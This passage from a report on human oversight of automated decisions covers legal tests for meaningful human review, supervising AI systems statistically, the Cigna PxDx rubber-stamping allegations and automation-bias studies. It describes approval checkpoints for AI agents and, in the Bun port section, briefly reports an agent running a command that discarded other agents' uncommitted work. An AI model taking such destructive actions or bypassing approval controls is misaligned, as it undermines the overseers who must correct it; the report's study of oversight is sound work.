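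Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes that avoiding the label requires real human responsibility for accuracy. The definition doesn't govern decisions about people, but it would be strange if a newspaper had to examine an AI-written weather warning more carefully than a bank examines a loan refusal.

### The UK's meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

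The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and ministers can make regulations that specify what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already described the term in its guidance on AI, written for the old Article 22. Under that guidance, reviewers must take an active part, check the recommendation and weigh it against all the available information, including factors outside the system. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A reviewer who routinely applies it does not meet the standard.

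The UK is now as strict as the EU about what counts as human involvement but more permissive about decisions made without it. A company may generally automate significant decisions fully if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a medical history. A UK insurer refusing claims for burst pipes might therefore do better to admit that the process is automated and have its reviewers handle complaints.

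### California's three conditions

California has the most exact definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

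Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. That person must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition matters most because the reviewer must act in each case to satisfy it, whereas training can satisfy the first and a job description the third. A business that does not meet all three must generally notify people before using the technology, let them opt out and explain on request how it reached a decision. It may refuse the opt-out in some cases, for instance if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result.

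These rules apply to significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. The agency dropped insurance from that list before finishing the regulations, so they would cover the plumber's loan but not the burst pipe claim.

### Health insurance denials in California and Arizona

California has a separate statute for health insurance, SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, so the statute combines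 output review with some system supervision.

Arizona's HB 2175 took effect on 1 July 2026. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This usefully covers a nurse's summary as well as an AI system's output, since a tired doctor can just as easily approve either without checking it.

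Both statutes deal with denials, so neither requires a doctor to catch the mistake if the AI recommends paying for an unnecessary scan. This focus makes sense for protecting patients, but an insurer can meet these rules without controlling all of its system's errors.

### A reviewer who approves everything in seconds

Suppose a trained reviewer has full authority to overturn recommendations. They open each file, see what the AI recommends and click "approve" about five seconds later. In six months they have never changed a result. (The allegations about Cigna's doctors, who reportedly signed off denials in batches, resemble this.)

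Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the decisions would very probably count as solely automated. The reviewer has authority over them but no influence in practice, and nobody could consider all the relevant data in five seconds. The decisions could still be legal if an exception applies, but the company would have to prove that it does. It would also have to offer a genuine human review afterwards, which would take more than the same reviewer clicking "approve" again.

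The classification is the same under the UK test, but the consequences are milder. In California, the reviewer meets the first and third conditions but not the second, so a lender would have to give applicants the notice, the explanation and, usually, the opt-out.

The AI Act has the most detailed provisions on oversight, but it is the least certain of these laws to cover the problem. If the software gives the reviewer all five abilities in Article 14, as it may, the provider has arguably met its obligation. The bank has appointed somebody with the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. A regulator could object that the reviewer lacked the necessary support, or that the bank ignored instructions to examine each case properly. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is certain to succeed until the Commission or a court says what effective oversight requires.

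The health insurance statutes leave much less room for cursory review. A California physician who spends five seconds on a case has not reviewed and considered the patient's history, and an Arizona medical director who does the same has not exercised independent judgement. A denial made this way breaks the law, and giving the patient notice does not make it lawful.

All these tests leave out whether the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file, reads every document and thinks independently would probably satisfy every law described here, even if they missed most of the errors. An organisation can therefore meet the legal standard for human involvement without knowing whether its reviewers improve decisions.

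| Law | What it requires of the person | Does the five-second reviewer pass? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Actual influence, according to official guidelines | Very probably not; the decision counts as automated | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Possibly | Applies from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
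| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Uncertain; depends on "support" and the provider's instructions | Same dates |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Meaningful involvement | No; safeguards apply | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Understanding, case-by-case analysis and authority | No; notice and usually an opt-out apply | In force; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
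| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician's own decision on medical necessity | No; the denial is unlawful | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director's individual review and independent judgement | No; the denial is unlawful | In force since 1 July 2026 |

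## Choosing between reviewing outputs and supervising the system

The claims company has 90 hours of reviewers' time a week, which it can use to review individual recommendations, supervise the system that makes them, or both. Data protection law pushes it towards reviewing individual recommendations, because the tests for human involvement depend on what a person did in a particular case. But some failures can't be detected from any single case, however carefully it is reviewed.

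### What each approach can find

Suppose a policy lapsed after a pipe burst but before the plumber issued an invoice, and the AI recommends refusing the claim because it mistook the invoice date for the date of the leak. A reviewer who opens the invoice can spot the mistake and approve the payment before the claimant hears anything. A supervisor who watches the system's overall figures can't, because one wrong date among 5,000 recommendations doesn't noticeably change them.

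Suppose building costs rise by 15% and the AI keeps recommending offers based on last year's prices. Every offer is a little low but none looks absurd, and a reviewer who sees dozens a day may come to think of them as normal. A supervisor who compares offers with final repair bills would see the gap between them widen.

Software also tends to make the same mistake on every similar case. If the model overlooks optional cover for garden walls, it will probably do so whenever a customer has bought it. Each of the three reviewers might correct two or three of these claims without knowing that the others had too. Someone who read all the overrides together would see that they came from one fault and could have it fixed, then look for earlier claimants whose cover the reviewers had also missed.

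Unequal treatment is just as hard to spot, since a reviewer can't tell from one refusal whether the system would have paid an identical claim from another neighbourhood. A recommendation can also look normal when the system shouldn't be making it. If a company buys software for household claims and a branch office starts using it for shops, the reviewer still sees a claim and an amount. A supervisor with a list of approved uses and a count of claims by type would notice that the system was handling shop claims.

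Supervision can miss errors too. If the AI starts wrongly refusing ten claims a week and wrongly paying ten others, the denial rate stays the same. It is also slow. By the time a figure has changed enough for anyone to notice, the denial letters have gone out, and fixing the software doesn't pay the claims that were wrongly refused.

### Ten extra denials a week

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 weekly claims come from people in older homes. The AI has been recommending denial for 20 of them a week, or 4%. Then the provider updates the software, and it starts to misclassify some sudden leaks as gradual wear, which the policy excludes. Recommended denials rise to 30 a week, or 6%, and the extra ten are all wrong.

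If the reviewers share the work evenly, each used to see about seven denials a week from this group and now sees ten, scattered among nearly 1,700 recommendations. Each of the ten looks plausible on its own. The photographs show an old pipe with some corrosion, and the letter cites a real exclusion.

A supervisor can use a z-score to test whether the rise in the denial rate is more than chance. The z-score is the difference between the two periods' rates divided by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance. To calculate the standard error, the supervisor assumes the rate didn't change and pools both periods to get a single denial rate.

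| | One week before and one after | Four weeks before and four after |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 20 of 500, then 30 of 500 | 80 of 2,000, then 120 of 2,000 |
| Pooled rate | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 | 200 / 4,000 = 0.05 |
| Standard error | √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0138 | √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0069 |
| z-score | 0.02 / 0.0138 ≈ 1.45 | 0.02 / 0.0069 ≈ 2.9 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if nothing changed | About 15% | About 0.4% |

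One week's figures are inconclusive, but four weeks' figures are hard to explain by chance, because four times as many claims halve the standard error, which doubles the z-score.

The supervisor has to look at the right group, though. If the denial rate stays at 4% everywhere else, the company's four-week total rises from 800 denials to 840, out of 20,000 claims. That gives a z-score of about 1.0, so someone who watched only the overall rate would see nothing unusual. But splitting the figures into many groups produces false alarms. With 20 groups and an alarm at a z-score of 2, chance alone would set off about one alarm per check.

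A z-score of 2.9 doesn't explain the rise. A cold winter might have exposed more worn-out pipes, in which case the denials could be right. Reviewers can use the statistics to decide which group of claims to check, but they have to read the 120 denials to find out what went wrong. In this example, about 40 of the denials are wrong, and the company has to reopen those claims.

Incident reports can miss this kind of harm as well. In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues raise the problem that harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Each of the 40 claimants has only a letter about a corroded pipe and does not know that the denial rate has risen.

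### What a supervisor needs

To run that test, the supervisor needed to know which system and version handled the claims and when the version changed. So supervision starts with an inventory of the AI systems in use, including each system's purpose and owner. The inventory also shows when someone is using a system outside its intended scope.

The supervisor also needs performance thresholds set in advance, each with an action attached. Otherwise, people can explain away every bad week. A long record makes thresholds more sensitive. If years of data had established the 4% rate, the company could expect 20 denials a week from this group, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A single week with 30 denials would then be 2.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which would justify reading files but not shutting the system down.

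Complaints can reveal errors that the reviewers missed, but they are a biased sample of errors. People complain about wrongful denials but rarely about overpayments, and some who were wrongly refused give up without complaining. The supervisor should therefore read complaints alongside overrides, appeals and repair bills.

Change control means that nobody alters the model, its instructions or its data without a record and a check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests sorting changes by risk. Rewording a prompt might need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full governance review. This sorting is sensible, but IMDA warns that small changes can have large effects in complex systems, so even the light check should include a test.

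Finally, the supervisor needs authority to stop the system. If stopping it requires approval from a committee that meets every four weeks, another 40 people could get wrongful denials while the supervisor waits.

Insurance Thought Leadership recommends basing the baseline amount of checking on risk rather than the calendar, and increasing scrutiny after events such as a model update, a jump in overrides or complaints, a new product, or an unexpected difference between groups of customers. A company that cuts back its checking should be able to produce the evidence that justified the cut. This principle seems right to me only if someone has the job of noticing those events.

 

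In 2025, Rao and colleagues collected the practical difficulties from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects people more widely. Monitoring the claims company's denial rates belongs mainly to the first kind, and monitoring its reviewers' behaviour mainly to the third.

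Several of the difficulties would affect the claims company directly. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and clearer guidance on how to respond to anomalies. They had trouble setting baselines, detecting drift and combining logs from different parts of a system. They also struggled to expand human monitoring as fast as organisations were rolling out AI, and nobody had settled how often to monitor or how to divide the work between people and software.

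The hardest problem is probably the lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the right answers. The company knows its denial rate every Friday but not its error rate, because the correct answer to a claim may emerge only months later through an appeal, or never. Rao and colleagues draw on practitioners' accounts and existing literature, so their work is better evidence that these problems are common than of how much damage they do.

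### Two formal accounts of the person's role

Two recent papers try to define human involvement precisely, and they draw the lines in different places.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. Someone in the loop is a necessary part of each decision, while someone on the loop is positioned to make corrections.

According to Baum and Laux, the corrective person can act on the model, the reviewer, the reviewer's tools, the surrounding organisation and the decision itself. A supervisor at the claims company could therefore respond to missed errors by redesigning the screen or lowering a reviewer's quota, without changing the model.

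Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for a corrective role in which someone is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and can substantially reduce the risks. The same person can approve claims and oversee the system, but someone who runs a process may find it hard to view it critically. Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, with one person watching individual decisions, another looking for patterns and a third checking compliance.

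A supervisor who stands outside the process may still not have an independent view. Baum and Laux describe a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care whose sense of risk has come to match the system's after long use. A claims supervisor could have the same problem if they judge what denial rate is normal only from the AI's past recommendations.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, examine how much the computation depends on the person. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate. An oracle machine can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs.

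In what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries to the person, so its result doesn't depend on the person, who can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the machine makes one real query at the end and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction. In an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, the machine makes several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit, and computes between them.

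A route planner, for example, could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the trip with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops. These approaches can differ in practice even when they are mathematically equivalent. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to choosing from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, but no driver could read a list that long.

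The two accounts classify some of the claims company's options differently:

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each recommendation or block it | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The recommendation takes effect unless a reviewer cancels it | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| A reviewer reads the AI's analysis and sets the payment | In the loop | Endpoint action |
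| A reviewer and the AI work through the claim together | In the loop | Involved interaction |
| A supervisor changes the rules for next week's claims | On the loop | No direct equivalent, since the model describes a single computation |

The company can use both tests. Baum and Laux's shows what happens if the reviewer is off sick, and Chiodo and colleagues' shows how much a reviewer who is present can change.

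Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and breaks one large black box into smaller ones. But after a long exchange, it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. They call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. That may be too strong, since an investigator could sometimes rerun a claim with one answer changed and see whether the result changes.

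The approach Chiodo and colleagues prefer also doesn't scale well, because three reviewers can't have a long exchange with the software about each of 5,000 claims a week. "Trivial" is a misleading word for the power to stop a system, which they themselves regard as a crucial safety role.

### Delegate, assist or reserve

Insurance Thought Leadership criticises organisations that begin by choosing what percentage of outputs to audit. It would have them decide first which decisions the AI may make, and sort them into three groups:

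- **Delegate:** the AI decides, because the pattern is stable and the consequences of a mistake are under control.
- **Assist:** the AI analyses or recommends, and a named person decides. (Insurance Thought Leadership calls this "augment".)
- **Reserve:** a person decides, because the matter involves values, precedent or serious consequences.

Both delegated and assisted decisions need supervision of the system, but assisted decisions also need output review. An organisation can consider a decision's stakes, reversibility, volume and speed when choosing whether to delegate it or keep it assisted.

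Having a person decide makes more sense when the stakes are high, especially if nobody can undo the result. It is easy to overestimate how reversible a decision is. An insurer can pay a wrongly denied claim six months late, but the family may have spent the winter in a damp house. A reversible mistake also stays in place until somebody finds it.

A large number of similar decisions leaves reviewers little time for each one but gives the supervisor enough data to find patterns. If the company handles only 20 claims a year for damaged musical instruments, it can't learn much from the denial rate, so somebody should read all 20.

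A system can act too fast for a person to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly the time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, after 19 minutes with nothing to do. When a system acts this fast, people have to do most of their work beforehand, by setting limits and testing it.

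The claims company might delegate to the AI the small claims it recommends paying in full. It might have the AI assist with denials and large reductions, and reserve any accusation of fraud for a person. If the AI recommends denying 4% of all claims, the three reviewers would have 200 denials a week and could spend 27 minutes on each. If one reviewer became a full-time supervisor, the other two would still have 18 minutes per denial.

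This is a large improvement if the most harmful errors are among the denials, but the company would have to check that they are. Nobody would routinely read most of the other 4,800 recommendations, so the company would rely on its supervisor to notice overpayments and offers that were slightly too low.

Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how systems exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security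 changes.

The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licensing costs but gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method without showing how well it works. Dayos also has an advantage over the claims company, because an employee knows at once whether a password reset has worked, while a claimant may not know that an offer is too low. But even a password reset is harder to reverse than it looks if an intruder requested it.

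### Approval points for AI agents

Singapore's framework places human approval at critical steps, since an AI agent that needs approval for every step is of little use. The government launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

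IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

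An agent at the claims company could then read policies and request repair quotes freely, but would have to stop before sending a denial letter. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour requires some supervision first, because someone has to know what the agent normally does.

IMDA prefers that organisations enforce checkpoints through controls built into the surrounding software rather than instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass. For example, if the software requires an approval code for every letter, the agent can't send one without approval, even if it fails to follow its instructions. IMDA also suggests blocking an action by default if the human approver is unreachable.

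Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, divides these permissions finely. It can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A user can permanently approve a particular command for a project. If a later command resembles the approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. Permanent approvals spare the user many interruptions but make the user's safety depend more on the software that decides what looks suspicious.

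IMDA combines these checkpoints with automated monitoring of what the agent does between them. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until a person has reviewed the alert.

### Supervising half a million lines of code

Software engineering offers an example of supervision where reading every output was impractical. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model used, so he had an interest in the project's success.

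The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, and the finished change added more than a million lines. A person would have needed about 35 eight-hour days just to read it at one line a second.

Sumner relied on tests instead. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each a statement about what the program should do. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one. Separate AI reviewers also looked for reasons each change might fail. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the agent that had written it. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

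Sumner still read some of the output, but when he found a problem, he changed the process that had produced it. He began with three hours of planning and a trial on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same place started disrupting one another's work, and one ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid such commands, then resumed the run.

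By July the Rust version appeared to be running on millions of devices, according to the programmer Willison (2026), who found its file names inside Anthropic's coding tool. Such wide use is good evidence that the port worked, but it can't rule out faults in situations that haven't come up in testing or use.

The conditions for Bun's AI-assisted port to Rust were unusually favourable. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

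The claims company's nearest equivalent to a million assertions is a collection of old claims whose correct outcomes it has established. It could run these claims through every new version of the software before release. If the collection had included enough sudden leaks in older homes, the company could have caught the faulty update before anyone received a denial letter.

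## Checking that reviewers have the time and catch the errors

The claims company can detect when a new version of the software has got worse by running old claims through it, but this test doesn't cover what its three reviewers do with the recommendations they receive. The company also has to check whether the reviewers have time to examine a claim, and whether they catch the errors when they do. It can check the first with arithmetic alone.

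### Sixty-five seconds per claim

Three reviewers with 30 hours a week each have 90 hours in total, or about 65 seconds for each of 5,000 recommendations. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 260 words in that time, with no time left to look at the photographs.

Suppose the company times some careful reviews and finds that it takes six minutes to open the policy, compare the photographs with the repair quote and write down a reason. At that pace, 5,000 claims need 500 hours, the work of about 17 reviewers. Those 17 would have only ten hours to spare between them, so in a week when one was on holiday, about 200 claims would have to wait or go unchecked. The three reviewers the company has could check 900 claims properly, or 18%.

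Average review time can mislead because some claims are simpler than others. If 4,000 of them need only 20 seconds each, those take about 22 hours, which leaves about four minutes for each of the other 1,000. But someone has to decide which claims are simple, and if the AI does, reviewers will spend the least time on the mistakes it makes most confidently.

This calculation can show that reviewers don't have enough time, but not whether they use the time they have. It is still worth doing first, because if a proper check takes six minutes and reviewers have one, the company knows without an experiment that they aren't doing proper checks.

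To give reviewers more time, the insurer could let the AI pay claims by itself and have people review only the denials. The three reviewers would then have 27 minutes for each denial. Similarly, at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, software paid the straightforward claims and doctors signed off on the denials, but the doctors reportedly spent much less than 27 minutes on each.

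### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The reporters had seen internal documents and interviewed former Cigna officials.

PxDx uses a list showing which diagnoses Cigna will accept as grounds to pay for each test or treatment. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. If the two match on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can refuse it as medically unnecessary.

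Former employees told the reporters that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, hardly more than the claims company's reviewers have for one week's 5,000 claims. One director refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

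One of the claims she refused was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, which Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had taken on his own physician's orders. The test confirmed the deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably couldn't have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

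In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, appeals would reverse at most 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals.

The reviewers' lack of time was part of PxDx's design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx made refusals cheap, refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without checking them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

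Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that a refusal did not deny patients care, because they had already been treated, and that most paid nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim. On a fact page about the process, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PxDx, that refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

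These are fair points about how much harm PxDx could do, since a refused vitamin D test is much less serious than a refused operation. But the points don't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in about a second. If the director only had to confirm that two codes didn't match, the signature added nothing, because the software had already checked that. Deciding whether a particular patient needed the test required someone to look at the patient's records.

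### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court did not decide whether the reported figures were true. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

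The patients alleged that their policies promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed the refusals. The judge disagreed, ruling that the policy's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

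The judge let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties in running their benefit plans and had broken California's unfair competition law, but dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six named plaintiffs dropped out. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their claims, because Cigna sends a separate letter after each PxDx refusal and had no such letters for them. The three had no evidence to the contrary, and patients usually can't see how an insurer refused a claim.

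Cigna disputes the legal significance of the 1.2-second figure, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) it also calls the figure inaccurate. It says its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx uses a fixed rule to compare two codes, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though far simpler than the AI at the claims company. The doctor's position is much the same with either system, because software proposes a refusal and the doctor signs it.

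The case is still far from a verdict. Another plaintiff left in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), so two remain. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments about the class would run until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

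Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. In a letter to Cigna, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denials, but ProPublica explains that this figure concerned prior authorisations, which are requests for approval before treatment. PxDx refusals could be wrong much less often, and Muney maintains that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. So the reported times are strong evidence that the doctors weren't reviewing individual patients' needs, but we can't tell from them how many mistakes a real review would have caught.

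### When the reviewer agrees with a wrong answer

Giving reviewers more time would not guarantee that they catch errors. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that outsiders can see whether an organisation has assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor guide to whether the overseer can really override the system. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who asked 40 clinicians to judge from scans of 200 knees whether a ligament had torn.

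Each clinician in the crossover study read the same scans with and without AI help, in random order and two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare the two answers. In 8,000 readings with the AI, the clinicians made 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI but followed its wrong answer. The researchers attributed those errors to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the errors, not of the scans. Automation bias spoiled only 1.7% of the readings, while the AI corrected the clinician in 10.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. (Some of the 132 may not be automation bias at all, because people sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Clinicians occasionally switched from right to wrong even when the AI was right.)

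The cases where the AI erred are more useful for designing oversight. It was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those. That is a respectable detection rate, but the clinicians missed about a third of the AI's errors even though they had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand and had been told not to rely on it completely.

None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore can't detect automation bias by asking its reviewers about it.

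An earlier experiment had a more worrying result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, HealthITAnalytics reports a fall from about 82% to 45.5%. (That this figure also appears in the knee study is a coincidence.)

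Experience helped, but the best group still accepted or otherwise missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The radiologists had to choose among several categories of suspicion, which leaves more room for persuasion than deciding whether a ligament has torn. This may partly explain why they did so much worse than the clinicians reading knee scans.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the cases, the software had marked at least one aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that wasn't there. These false findings made the radiologists more suspicious that there was an aneurysm, and the inexperienced ones recommended more intensive follow-up.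 The equivalent at the claims company would be a fraud flag that makes an innocent claimant look guilty to the reviewer.

Having an AI explain its recommendations might help reviewers spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions in all. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

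Evaluators who had AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the same decision as the AI, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. Those who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. Both groups still made better decisions than people working alone, so following the AI was often sensible. But the reasons seem to have made the AI more persuasive without helping people recognize its mistakes. A claims reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph about gradual wear may find it harder to notice that the pipe burst overnight.

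### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than at the claims company, where one recommendation in 50 is wrong. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, and half of the brain scans had a false finding. A reviewer at the claims company who spends 65 seconds on each claim will come across an error about once every 54 minutes.

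People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed this with radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

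The images were the same, so the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the difference. When people rarely find what they are looking for, they tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting it. This is partly reasonable, since most suspicious shadows in a screening programme turn out to be harmless. But it means the claims company could overestimate its detection rate if it gave reviewers a practice set in which half the claims were wrong.

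Attention also declines over a shift. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A claims reviewer's job is more varied, so the decline may be smaller. Still, a reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations that day has had very little practice at finding errors.

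These effects make a good AI harder to oversee than a poor one. If the provider halves the error rate, an error reaches each reviewer about every two hours instead of every hour, and the reviewer may be more likely to miss it.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also become less able to judge a case without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths.

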